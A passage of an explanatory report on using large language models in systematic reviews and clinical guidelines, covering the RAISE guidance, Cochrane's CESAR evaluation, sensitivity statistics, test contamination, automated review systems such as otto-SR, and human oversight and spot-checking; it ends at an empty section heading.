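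The panel may have been wrong, because surgeons have to do something for these patients and a tentative suggestion may help them more than none. But whether to give advice based on almost no evidence is a decision about how a professional body should use its authority, and the panel has to explain that decision to surgeons and patients. A team that uses an LLM for drafting should at least make "no recommendation" a possible answer.

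LLMs may be more useful earlier, when a panel is deciding what to ask. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Artificial Intelligence in Guideline Development and Implementation* cites a study in which an LLM proposed 22 relevant questions for a guideline, 11 of which the panel hadn't suggested. This is some evidence that LLMs can widen a question that people have framed too narrowly, although the list doesn't show which questions would have changed the advice.

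The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects organisations that develop guidelines, has set out eight principles for using AI: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, *Guidelines International Network*, 2025). GIN doesn't give detailed instructions for particular tools, but it says that guideline groups should report their use of AI in a structured way, set aside money for it and involve AI experts.

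*GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, a newer checklist, tells groups that use AI to propose questions or outcomes to record their prompts and any role they asked the AI to play. It also warns that using AI to find out what patients value may under-represent some groups. An LLM would give the ministry's panel a plausible answer about how villagers weigh a lower risk of stroke against daily pills, but probably little of the writing it was trained on came from villagers with high blood pressure, and the panel could ask some of them directly.

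Published work on using AI in living guidelines, which organisations update as soon as important new evidence appears, doesn't yet cover the panel's work of making recommendations. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* (Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,090 records up to March 2026 and found only three studies, one of them from 2009, that described a way to use AI or automation in such guidelines. All three dealt with finding, processing or updating evidence. None used AI to make recommendations or explained how the developers would govern the AI or control its quality. The search excluded ordinary guidelines, such as the one on hernias, so it doesn't show that panels aren't using LLMs. Members may well be using them informally without recording it.

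### Summaries after publication

AI also restates findings after the review authors have approved the final text. Wiley, which publishes Cochrane's reviews, has licensed them to companies that make AI assistants for clinicians. Wiley and Abridge announced in a press release that nearly 10,000 reviews will be available to the Abridge Assistant, which supports clinicians in more than 300 American health systems. The assistant combines published evidence with the patient's chart and the conversation between patient and clinician, and will show Cochrane's findings as short summaries with citations. The trade magazine R&D World reports a similar deal with OpenEvidence, which more than 40% of American physicians use.

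Clinicians with ten minutes per patient don't have time to read a 100-page review, and a summary of a Cochrane review is probably better than a summary of whatever a chatbot finds. Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's chief executive, said she hoped the OpenEvidence deal would help ensure that AI outputs "are based on the best possible evidence". But a summary based on excellent evidence can still change "may" to "does". The review authors chose "may" and put their names to it, but they won't see the sentence the assistant writes for a particular patient. Clinicians can follow the citation, though Abridge users need a Wiley subscription to read the full text. Neither announcement includes figures on how often the summaries preserve a review's certainty rating.

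The same thing can happen to the ministry's brief when a busy adviser pastes it into a chatbot and asks for three bullet points. The analysts can prepare for this by writing the three bullet points themselves and putting them at the top. They could also ask a few common chatbots to summarise the finished brief before sending it, and check what is left out. If most of the summaries omit the nurses, the analysts should mention them in the same sentence as the 5 mmHg figure and repeat the test.

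## Testing whether a tool can take over a step

The ministry's team has to decide whether to use an LLM to screen its 10,000 records. It knows that LLM screeners have found between 32% and 100% of the relevant studies in published tests, and that a tool's average performance on other reviews is a poor predictor of its performance on the next one. RAISE is the main attempt to give review teams a method for making this kind of decision.

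### Five questions before using a tool

RAISE began with people from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which produces reviews on social policy) and an international group that works on automating reviews. According to Thomas and Hair, RAISE ran an online survey, which drew 164 responses, and posted a first paper in September 2024. More than 30 other authors joined, and in summer 2025 RAISE replaced that paper with three. The first has recommendations for everyone involved, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. In March 2026, RAISE added a table to the third paper showing, task by task, what the tools could be trusted with as of February.

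The third paper, Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, also contains the "responsible handover framework", five questions that a team works through before it adopts a tool. The paper lists the checks under each question, and the last column of the table applies them to the ministry's review.

| Question | What to check | In the ministry's review |
|---|---|---|
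| What is the tool for? | Does its intended use match the task? Can the team record the model version and prompts? | A tool built to find drug trials may not suit trials of health workers |
| Where did the training and test data come from? | Which languages, countries and dates do they cover? Did the developer keep test data separate? | A test on English-language papers doesn't cover the Spanish trials |
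| Does it perform well enough? | Has anyone published a test that others can replicate? Could performance change over time? | The team needs to choose a minimum sensitivity first |
| Can the team use it? | Does the team have the skills, training, support and money? | Someone has to write and test the screening prompt |
| Are the terms acceptable? | Who owns the uploaded material? Are there conflicts of interest? | The library's licence may forbid uploading trial reports |

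The team then makes one of three decisions. It can proceed if there is strong evidence that the tool works for this use and the limitations are manageable. It can proceed with mitigations if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps, or if the risks are moderate and the team can monitor them. It should not proceed if nobody has tested the tool for this use, if the developer discloses too little to judge it, or if the team can't reduce the risks.

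Flemyng gives reasons to stop considering a tool, such as performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, or terms that let the developer train models on the team's documents with no way to opt out. She also suggests asking the developer for missing information before giving up on a tool, because some developers published it after Cochrane asked.

For now, she writes, the recommendation for every LLM-based tool is to proceed with mitigations, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough to skip extra checks. The checks a team needs depend on the task.

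### What RAISE recommends for each task

RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane has reproduced. If a use is "acceptable", the team can use the output directly, provided they allow for the tool's limitations. "Human verification required" usually means a person reads the whole output and corrects it. "Requires validation within the review" means the team must first test the tool on this review and find that it performs adequately, for instance as well as people do. "Exploratory and supplementary" output can serve as a starting point or an extra, but can't replace an established method. If a use is "not acceptable", the output has such serious limitations that nobody should rely on it.

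The table combines three accounts of which tasks fall into which category. The later rows need some caution because they come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* by Nested Knowledge, the company that sells AutoLit. The company warns that its reading of RAISE may differ from the intended meaning.

| Task | Tool | Recommendation | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions, drafting a protocol | LLMs | Verification | Cochrane |
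| Getting a first sense of the literature | Topic-clustering software, AI agents | Acceptable | Cochrane |
| Finding keywords for a search | Software that counts words and subject headings | Acceptable, alongside other methods | Cochrane |
| Translating a search between databases | LLMs | Verification | Thomas and Hair |
| Finding studies for the review | AI search tools | Exploratory and supplementary | Nested Knowledge |
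| Screening | Classifiers and LLMs | Validation | Thomas and Hair |
| Data extraction | LLMs | Validation | Thomas and Hair |
| Judging risk of bias | LLMs | Validation, and only as a supplement to people | Nested Knowledge |
| Coding themes in qualitative studies | LLMs | A person confirms each suggestion | Nested Knowledge |
| Pooling results | Standard statistical software | Acceptable | Nested Knowledge |
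| Pooling results | LLMs | Not acceptable | Nested Knowledge |
| Drafting text | LLMs | Verification | Thomas and Hair |
| Interpreting results across studies | LLMs | Advised against | Nested Knowledge |

The table has two exceptions to Flemyng's general rule, one more permissive and one stricter. Agents are acceptable for a first look at the literature, though not for the formal search, and LLMs are not acceptable for pooling. The second exception hardly limits the ministry, because ordinary software can do the pooling and an LLM can still write the code if the statistician can check it.

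RAISE is also sceptical about ranking tools. It calls the usual rules for when to stop reading "largely overconfident", in a passage that Nested Knowledge quotes.

Other guidance is stricter in places. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of 51 recommendations for reviews in software engineering, recommends using generative AI only to check people's work when judging risk of bias or the strength of evidence. One reason it gives is that software engineering has no agreed tools for judging bias in many of its study types, so nobody can consistently measure how well an AI does it. Health reviewers have an agreed tool, RoB 2, but they disagree so often when using it that an AI's performance is similarly hard to measure.

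### When a rough answer is enough

*Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas, 2026) describes a useful application in the exploratory category. AI charts what research exists on a broad topic within days or weeks, so that officials and reviewers can settle on a question together. One or two researchers first screen a benchmark set of more than 100 records. An LLM screens the same set, and if it misses few enough of the relevant records, it screens the remaining records.

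The ministry could use such a map when choosing between the blood pressure question and the stroke question. The map would show roughly how many studies cover health workers, pharmacists, combination pills and salt limits. A full review would follow, so an error in the map would probably do little harm.

The harm would be greater if officials saw few studies of pharmacists on the map and dropped that option. Hollands and colleagues warn that good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one kind of study, such as studies that use another discipline's terms. They advise checking any apparent gap with an extra search. They say that using a map to decide which new research to fund goes beyond exploration, unless someone has established that the map is accurate enough.

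### Checking the output or testing the tool

Verification and validation both involve people checking AI, but they suit different tasks. Verification suits a draft question of a sentence or two, or a translated search of perhaps a page, because a librarian can read all of it and fix any mistakes. The tool's overall error rate doesn't matter much when a person has checked the particular output.

Screening produces 10,000 decisions. Verifying them all would take a reviewer the same 83 hours as screening without the LLM. Verifying only the records the LLM kept would be quicker but would miss any trial it wrongly rejected. So the team instead validates the tool by having people screen a sample and comparing the LLM's decisions with theirs. If the LLM does well enough, the team accepts its other decisions without reading those records. The team can then estimate how many of the unread records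 the LLM misjudged, but can't tell which ones.

For data extraction, the team could verify the 240 numbers behind the main blood pressure result and validate the LLM on a sample of the form's other 5,700 or so entries.

### How many relevant studies a test needs

Suppose people screen all 10,000 records, the LLM does the same, and it keeps every one of the 40 relevant studies. Its measured sensitivity is 100%. But an LLM with a true sensitivity of 95% would also find all 40 about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13), so the result doesn't rule that out. To find the lowest sensitivity that the result leaves plausible, the team looks for the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

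*L*⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *L* = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.93

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A perfect score on 40 studies shows that the tool's sensitivity is at least 93%. To show at least 95%, the team needs enough relevant studies, *n*, that 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. The smallest such number is 59, and the tool has to find them all. If it misses any, the team needs more:

| Relevant studies missed in the test | Needed to show 80% | Needed to show 90% | Needed to show 95% |
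|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

The ministry's search results contain only 40 relevant studies, too few for any test within this review to show 95% sensitivity, even if the LLM were perfect and people had screened every record to check it.

A more realistic test would also save some work. Two people might each screen the same random sample of 3,500 records, which would take each of them 29 hours and should turn up about 14 relevant studies. If the LLM keeps all 14, the team can be confident that its sensitivity is at least 80%. Even then, it could miss 5 of the 26 relevant studies among the unread records. A good tool could also easily fail this test, because an LLM with a true sensitivity of 95% would keep all 14 only about half the time.

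A benchmark of 100 records, the minimum that Hollands and colleagues suggest, can work for a broad map where a large share of the records are relevant. A random 100 from the ministry's search would probably contain no relevant studies. The team could add trials it already knows, but those tend to be easy to find.

When relevant studies are this rare, a team can't skip most of the reading and also have strong evidence that the tool is safe. The team can instead use the LLM as a second screener beside a person, where a mistake by the LLM alone does no damage, or rely partly on tests from other reviews with similar questions. Even a larger test shows only how the tool performs on one topic if all 59 studies come from the same review.

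### Cochrane's platform study

CESAR is designed to pool this kind of evidence across many reviews. Its protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), models it on the platform trials of the Covid-19 pandemic. Those trials compared several treatments with one shared control group, dropping treatments that failed and adding new ones as they appeared. In CESAR the treatments are AI tools, and the control is the usual method of two people working independently.

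According to Gartlehner's presentation to the National Academies, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the project will use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, chosen for convenience, and will assign tools to them at random. It will compare people alone, people with a tool, and the tool alone at screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. The researchers will record accuracy, time and ease of use. They will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results change.

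The project also plans to trace how errors affect the pooled results and certainty ratings. It defines a major error as one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, says this will be the first study to measure how AI errors affect a review's findings. That measurement would be more useful to the ministry than another sensitivity figure.

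Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane screened out any that weren't yet available, hadn't been evaluated or would cost too much to use widely. It then scored the rest on several criteria, and its AI methods group ranked a shortlist of nine. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge came top, and five others are in reserve. Nested Knowledge scored highest of the nine on agreement with RAISE, with 8 out of 10, but Laser AI scored 6, behind four tools that Cochrane didn't choose. Cochrane says that selection is not an endorsement.

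Gartlehner has a conflict of interest because he also works at RTI International, a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He discloses this and reports no personal interest in either tool.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. A journal published the protocol in August, but Cochrane doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

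### CESAR's thresholds

The project set its thresholds in advance. These are the ones that Flemyng published in June 2026:

| Measure | Floor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Data extraction: sensitivity | 92% | 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | 3% | 2% |
| Usability score | 57 | 75 |

For screening and extraction, CESAR drops a tool if its measured performance is worse than the floor, or if even the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval falls short of the target. Gartlehner's slides give slightly different figures for extraction, with a floor of 90% and a target of 98% for sensitivity, and a target of 2.5% for major errors. A team borrowing the thresholds should take them from the final protocol.

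It should also think about which end of the interval to use. Both published tables give the upper limit for every row. This is right for sensitivity, where higher is better, but the optimistic end for an error rate is the lower limit. Say a tool makes 15 major errors in 1,000 extracted items, an error rate of 1.5% with a confidence interval from about 0.8% to 2.5%. CESAR would drop this tool for exceeding 2% if it used the upper limit, even though the tool's measured rate is better than the target. It would keep the tool if it used the lower limit. The lower limit fits the project's explanation of the rule, so the column heading is probably a mistake.

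The sensitivity thresholds came largely from a survey of what people in the field expect. Three quarters of respondents want a tool to exceed the floor, and only a quarter want it to exceed the target. Expectations like these can be higher than what people achieve themselves. In the large comparison of data extraction with and without an LLM, described earlier, the people working without AI had a sensitivity of 86.5%, which would be below CESAR's floor if CESAR counts errors in the same way.

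### Why surviving isn't passing

A tool that stays in CESAR has not been shown to be good enough. The rules are there to catch tools that are clearly failing, and a small test rarely makes anything clear. Here are three tools that each find 90% of the relevant studies:

| Relevant studies found | 95% confidence interval | Result under CESAR's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% | Stays |
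| 36 of 40 | 76% to 97% | Stays |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | Dropped |

All three are above the 80% floor. The first two stay because their intervals extend above 95%, so they might still meet the target. CESAR would drop the third, which has the best evidence, because that evidence is good enough to show that it misses the target.

To show that a tool is adequate, the team has to look at the lower end of the interval. The tool that found 36 of 40 might have a true sensitivity of 76%, so it hasn't even been shown to meet the floor. When CESAR reports, a reader should therefore check the lower limits and the number of relevant studies behind them. The project describes its analysis as exploratory. All its reviews are also updates by teams that have already used their eligibility criteria at least once, so the tools may do better there than on a new question from a ministry.

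### How good the published tests are

Until CESAR reports, teams have to rely on published evaluations. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested LLMs on 440 review tasks (*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.52 for how completely they reported their methods, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Without those details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the researchers changed their plans after seeing the results.

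The researchers claimed that the LLM was ready for practical use in 47.5% of tasks, nearly always with qualifications. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk, so the literature isn't uniformly bad. But the missing details are often the ones a reader would need to judge whether a high score is real.

Most evaluations also leave out information a ministry would want, such as how much time a tool saves. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 articles published between January 2021 and early 2025, covering 65 tools. Only nine reported the time or work saved, although saving time is the main reason to use the tools. Only one was a randomised trial, and few tested a tool during a real review. None compared an LLM with an older kind of classifier, so a team choosing between the two for screening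 would have had no direct evidence. The field is growing quickly, with more than half of the articles published in 2024, and the search is now more than 18 months old.

Clark and colleagues used stricter inclusion criteria and included 19 studies. Most of these tested the AI on a single review or on whichever reviews were convenient. The share of relevant records that the AI wrongly excluded ranged from 1% to 83%, so the choice of review can determine whether a tool appears to work well or badly.

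Developers have an interest in evaluations that make their tools look good. Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, reports that Cochrane gave the number of evaluations by tool developers as one reason for running its own study. A company can also choose which independent results to advertise. Nested Knowledge highlights an outside evaluation from 2025 that found time savings of about 85% and recall above 90%. It doesn't mention extraction accuracy alongside these figures. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues put that accuracy at 72.9% for an earlier version of the company's feature. The advertised figures may be correct, but the ministry's team should also look for results that a company left out.

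### When the answers leak into the test

Flemyng and Lenkewitz ask their audience to compare two medical students. One scored 95% in the final exam after seeing a leaked copy a week earlier, and the other scored 68% without seeing it. Most people would rather trust the second student's medical knowledge.

An LLM can get a leaked copy in two ways. The first is through its training data. Researchers usually test screeners on published reviews because the right answers are already known, but a published review lists the studies it included, and the LLM may have been trained on that list. Suppose an LLM has memorised 30 of a review's 40 included studies and can find 80% of the ones it hasn't seen. It will find all 30 and about 8 of the other 10, so its measured sensitivity will be 95%, but its sensitivity on the ministry's new question would be 80%.

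Researchers seldom rule out the possibility that the reviews used to test a model were in its training data. Kitchenham and colleagues cite Madeyski and colleagues, who examined 29 papers on LLM screening. Of the papers that used published reviews as the benchmark, only one reported choosing reviews that could not have been in the training data.

The second leak comes from the researchers. If they try several prompts on the same records and report the best one, part of its score is luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true sensitivity of 90%, and the test set has 40 relevant studies. If their errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one prompt finds 39 or more, and the researchers would report a sensitivity of 97.5% or better. Similar prompts make overlapping errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers can avoid this problem by developing the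 prompt on one set of records and keeping a second set locked away for a single final test. Lai and colleagues found that researchers reported locking the test set in only one of 440 tasks, though some of the others may have done it without saying so.

Testing a tool inside a new review avoids the first leak, because nobody has published the answers yet. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend this kind of test, and the ministry's own validation would be one. CESAR partly avoids the first leak. An LLM may have seen the earlier version of each review, but it is less likely to have seen decisions about studies published since. The second leak can still happen in a new review if the team keeps adjusting its prompt using the same records it tests on.

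### When the model changes after the test

A tool may change after it has been validated. New models at least have version numbers, though the tests described earlier suggest that a newer version can miss more studies than the one it replaces. Kitchenham and colleagues worry more about unannounced changes. They write that the company running an LLM can alter its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the way it processes PDFs daily or even hourly.

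CESAR's ten repeat runs measure how much the answers vary by chance, but they all take place on one day, so they would miss a change that arrives three weeks later. The study's platform design helps with announced releases, since Cochrane can add a new version as a new tool.

The ministry's team could guard against changes in the LLM with little effort by setting aside a few hundred records that people have already screened, including every relevant study found so far, and running the LLM on them again before each new batch. If the LLM started rejecting trials that it used to keep, the team would stop and investigate. This would catch a large change but probably not a small one, because the set would contain too few relevant studies, as in the test with 14. The team could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model would stay the same unless someone changed it.

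### Who decides what is good enough

Neither RAISE nor CESAR settles how accurate a tool has to be. Cochrane acknowledges that there is no consensus on how correct a review should be, even when people do all the work, or on whether that standard should differ between types of review. The minimum accuracy could reasonably be different for a rough map of the evidence for a first meeting than for a review used to decide whether to hire thousands of health workers.

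The US National Academies may take a position when they update their 2011 standards for systematic reviews, which predate all of these tools. A committee is revising the standards with money from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds research comparing treatments. The committee's remit includes the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI". It is drawing on public webinars and has not yet published the new standards.

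In their presentation to the committee, Thomas and Hair proposed that it adopt RAISE's expectations, including that reviewers show AI will not compromise the rigour of their review. The proposal sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum error rate. If the committee accepts it unchanged, the ministry's team will still have to choose its own thresholds, and Flemyng advises doing so before testing the tool.

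## Fully automated reviews and the value of human checking

If the ministry's team sets a demanding threshold and finds a tool that meets it, they then have to decide whether anyone needs to check the tool's output.

### The case for taking people out

People make many mistakes in the routine steps. In the tests described earlier, one person screening alone missed 13% of the relevant studies, and people extracting data without AI got 11% of items wrong. People are also slow, and delay can harm patients. If hiring health workers would prevent 100 strokes a year, as in the earlier comparison, about eight preventable strokes occur each month the ministry waits for its review. A review with a few more errors that arrives ten months sooner could be better for patients, unless one of those errors leads the ministry to fund a programme that doesn't work.

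Some reviewers would welcome full automation. The New Republic asked Farhad Shokraneh, who specialises in systematic reviews at the universities of Oxford and Bristol, whether the tools would eventually replace him. "I hope so," he said, adding that losing his job would be fine if it meant his mother lived ten years longer.

The most striking evidence for automation comes from otto-SR, an LLM workflow from Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues. They described it in a preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, in June 2025. It used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction. The test had four phases, and in the first two the researchers also measured graduate-level human researchers on the same material:

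| Task | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | The original data, after blinded adjudication | 93.1% accuracy | 79.7% accuracy |
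| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original ratings, after blinded adjudication | Agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2 | Not compared |
| Updating | 146,276 records from 12 Cochrane reviews | The original pooled results | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies (the original authors) |

At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 1 of the ministry's 40 trials at screening, and the human researchers would miss about 7. In the updating phase, the new pooled results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao called the performance "superhuman" and wrote that the updates, equivalent to about 12 work-years, took two days.

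### How good were the people?

The human sensitivity of 81.7% is surprisingly low. Pairs of volunteers found 97.5% of relevant studies in the 2020 trial described earlier. Elicit, whose tool screens abstracts with a reported sensitivity of 97%, reports 98% for human pairs. Two AI tools with nearly the same sensitivity can therefore be 15 points ahead of people or a point behind them, depending on which people the developer chooses for comparison.

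Some of the gap probably comes from differences in the task. The 2020 trial covered only abstracts, while otto-SR's reference standard was the final list of included studies, so studies wrongly excluded at full text may also count as misses. Who does the screening also matters. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared LLMs with a review lead who knew the subject well and with four master's-level assistants who each screened a separate share of the records. The researchers warn that people with different training or expertise could have produced different results. A ministry would want to know whether otto-SR performs better than the team it would otherwise hire.

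Using the original reviews as the reference standard may have understated otto-SR's accuracy. In the updating phase, it found nearly twice as many eligible studies as the original authors. Some of these may be newer, but if the original authors overlooked others, the reviews in the screening test probably have similar gaps. Any overlooked study that otto-SR correctly kept in that test would have counted as a mistake.

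Cao and colleagues report that across the 12 Cochrane reviews otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies, with an upper quartile of 0.25. Under the usual way of calculating quartiles, this means that it wrongly excluded no studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. A promotional page from otto-SR claims that the tool found all 64 of the original studies and 54 more, but those figures add up to 118, not 114. If the total is 114 and 54 of the studies were new, otto-SR found only 60 of the original 64.

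The 0.98 for risk of bias isn't a kappa. It is Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance but assumes much less chance agreement when most ratings are the same. Take the earlier example of two raters who each call 90% of trials low risk and who agree on 85% of them. Their kappa is 0.17. With two categories, AC2 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 instead of 0.82, so

AC2 = (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.82

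The same ratings can look poor on one measure and excellent on the other, so otto-SR's 0.98 is not comparable with the much lower kappas that other LLMs reached on RoB 2. The 0.98 still means that otto-SR matched the reference ratings nearly every time. Trained people often disagree about RoB 2, so some of that success may depend on how the adjudicators settled the reference ratings.

### What the two days leave out

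*Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) points out that the figure of 12 work-years assumes one year per review. A year is roughly how long a review takes from start to finish, including weeks when no one is working on it, so it doesn't measure the work involved. People can also be much faster. Cruz and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which an experienced team using automation tools completed a whole review in two weeks.

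People also did part of the work. Users upload their own search results to otto-SR, so someone has to write and run the search. Two people then reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original Cochrane reviews, and the pooled results came from the data they verified. The promotional page lists the two days as processing time, which presumably excludes this checking. The updating phase is good evidence that an LLM and two careful people can bring a review up to date, but much weaker evidence of how well the LLM would do without them.

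Outsiders haven't been able to test otto-SR themselves. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, describes the tool as unreleased as of 2026. The guide's compiler spoke to the developers in 2025 but couldn't assess it without access. Independent tests matter because LLM screening results can vary more between reviews than between models, as Huotala and colleagues note, and otto-SR's screening test used only five reviews.

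### Newer systems and the steps they leave to people

Developers have since automated more of the process, usually by giving each step to a separate LLM agent. PARIS, the system mentioned earlier that scopes a question from a one-sentence goal, has a "conductor" agent that assigns work to 15 others and checks that each has produced its file before the next one starts. Cruz and colleagues, who built PARIS, compare it with other systems:

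| System | What the software covers | What people do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | Screening, extraction, risk of bias | Supply the search results, review discrepancies | Comparison with human researchers |
| PARIS | Scoping the question to drafting the manuscript | Decide on borderline studies, the adequacy of the collection and the outline | Two case studies |
| meta-pipe | Search to GRADE ratings and manuscript | Make decisions at five mandatory points | None |
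| LUMEN | Six phases of a review with meta-analysis | Not reported | Same direction of effect as published reviews on 13 outcomes |

LUMEN costs a median of $22.65 per review. One estimate of the staff cost of a conventional review is about $141,000. Even if that estimate is several times too high, LUMEN is far cheaper. But agreement on the direction of an effect is a weak test of accuracy. A system could pass it by finding a 1 mmHg fall in blood pressure when the true fall was 5 mmHg, and the ministry, which wants at least 3 mmHg, would then drop a good programme.

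PARIS has not been validated against human reviews. So far an internal reviewer agent has judged its output, and Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges tend to favour their own work. They also audited the records of their two case studies and found that retrieval was incomplete and that study counts changed as they passed between agents. Some decisions at the human checkpoints went unrecorded or were delegated by the researchers, who had designed the checkpoints themselves and had more reason than most to take them seriously.

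Governments want this kind of system. In October 2026, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which produces reports on clinical evidence, offered a $5.35 million prize for an AI-based way to gather and analyse such evidence. According to TechTarget's *AHRQ launches $8M health AI competition*, the agency hopes decision-makers could question a constantly updated body of evidence instead of requesting a static report, get alerts "when conclusions change", and receive specific analyses "within hours". The ministry could then ask on Monday morning how the result changes without nurses and have an answer by lunch. Nobody could check 40 trial reports in that time, so the system would depend on checks people had already done.

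### The case for keeping people

Cochrane's Rapid Reviews Methods Group writes guidance for reviews that take shortcuts to save time, such as having one person screen instead of two. Teams doing these reviews have the most to gain from AI, but the group tells them not to fully automate any step. Its statement, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025), refers to otto-SR's updates in its opening paragraph. It calls human oversight "a methodological imperative" and fully autonomous synthesis "a distant prospect".

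Some of the group's reasons concern errors. It cites Clark and colleagues' finding that AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions in 0% to 29% of cases (median 10%) and extracted data wrongly in 4% to 31% (median 14%). These rates come from older models, and better ones could make the argument obsolete. The group seems to expect this, since it plans to revisit the statement at least twice a year. Its other reason, that an AI can't be accountable for its mistakes, would still apply to a tool that made very few.

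The statement also requires a person to verify all AI outputs. Taken literally, this is stricter than RAISE, which for screening accepts validation on a sample, and it would eliminate the time savings the ministry hoped for.

The group is more enthusiastic about having AI check people. If one reviewer screens the ministry's records alone, an LLM could recheck every record that person excluded. With the error rates used earlier, it would flag about 1,580 records, including nearly all of the 5 relevant ones the reviewer missed. Rereading them would take 13 hours. Used this way, the tool can slow the review, but it can't remove any study the reviewer kept.

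Gartlehner and colleagues also warn of "a flood of low-quality reviews that are difficult to detect". This is plausible because each review costs only about $23. Someone could produce a thousand for $23,000 and submit the ones with convenient answers to journals whose peer reviewers work unpaid. A peer reviewer can see that a manuscript has a search, a flow diagram and a table of bias ratings, but would have to repeat some of the work to find out whether anyone had read the studies.

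We don't yet know whether AI-assisted reviews are worse on average. Jay and colleagues are comparing reviews with and without reported AI use, but authors who used AI without saying so will be counted in the second group. This would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. People who produce careless automated reviews seem especially unlikely to report using AI.

### Do people notice the mistakes?

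A person who approves everything delays a review without making it safer, so the case for oversight depends on how often people catch the AI's mistakes. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that they do so reliably.

There is little direct evidence from reviewers, and it isn't alarming. In the RobotReviewer trial and the large comparison of data extraction, both described earlier, people who started from an AI's answers were about as accurate as people who worked without them. But these averages don't show how reviewers behaved when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who accepts every answer from a tool that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time.

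Findings in medicine are similar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with LLMs and called the evidence "preliminary yet highly uncertain". They recommend trials that focus first on errors and safety, and interfaces that show when the model's answers are uncertain and make them easy to verify.

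For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a set of LLM agents that draft parts of a review and stop at mandatory checkpoints until a person approves the draft. 63 students, researchers and people from industry used it for a short session and then answered a survey. Of these, 22 (35%) said they would trust the AI's summaries and reports without further human checking.

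With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 47%. The survey also measured what people said, not what they did. A reviewer with a publication at stake may be more careful than a volunteer trying out new software, but someone who promises to check every summary may be less thorough by the two-hundredth. Islam and colleagues conclude that a checkpoint lets people verify but can't make them do so. The gaps in PARIS's checkpoint records, which reflect what researchers did, also suggest this.

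### What a spot check can find

Many teams would compromise by checking a sample. Take the LLM from the screening section, with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It excludes 7,970 of the ministry's records, of which 2 are relevant. A reviewer then reads a random 500 of the excluded records, which takes about four hours:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − 500/7,970)² ≈ 12%

About seven times out of eight, the reviewer finds nothing and reports that the check went well. For an 80% chance of finding at least one of the two, the reviewer would have to read about 4,400 records, which would take 37 hours.

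Finding no relevant records in a random sample of 500 excluded records is weak evidence that the LLM kept most of the relevant ones. If it had wrongly excluded 46 relevant records, more than the 38 it kept, the sample would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the reviewer couldn't rule out that many errors under the usual 95% standard.

Choosing which excluded records to check helps more than reading a few hundred extra. Some tools give each record a probability of inclusion, so the reviewer can read the 500 excluded records with the highest probabilities. If each of the two missed trials has a 60% chance of being among those, the reviewer will find at least one of them 84% of the time. This check won't find a trial that the LLM gave a low probability, perhaps because the abstract calls the health workers "village volunteers". To find such trials, the reviewer could search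 the excluded records for unusual terms, or look through the reference lists of the 38 trials that the LLM kept.

### What a full check leaves behind

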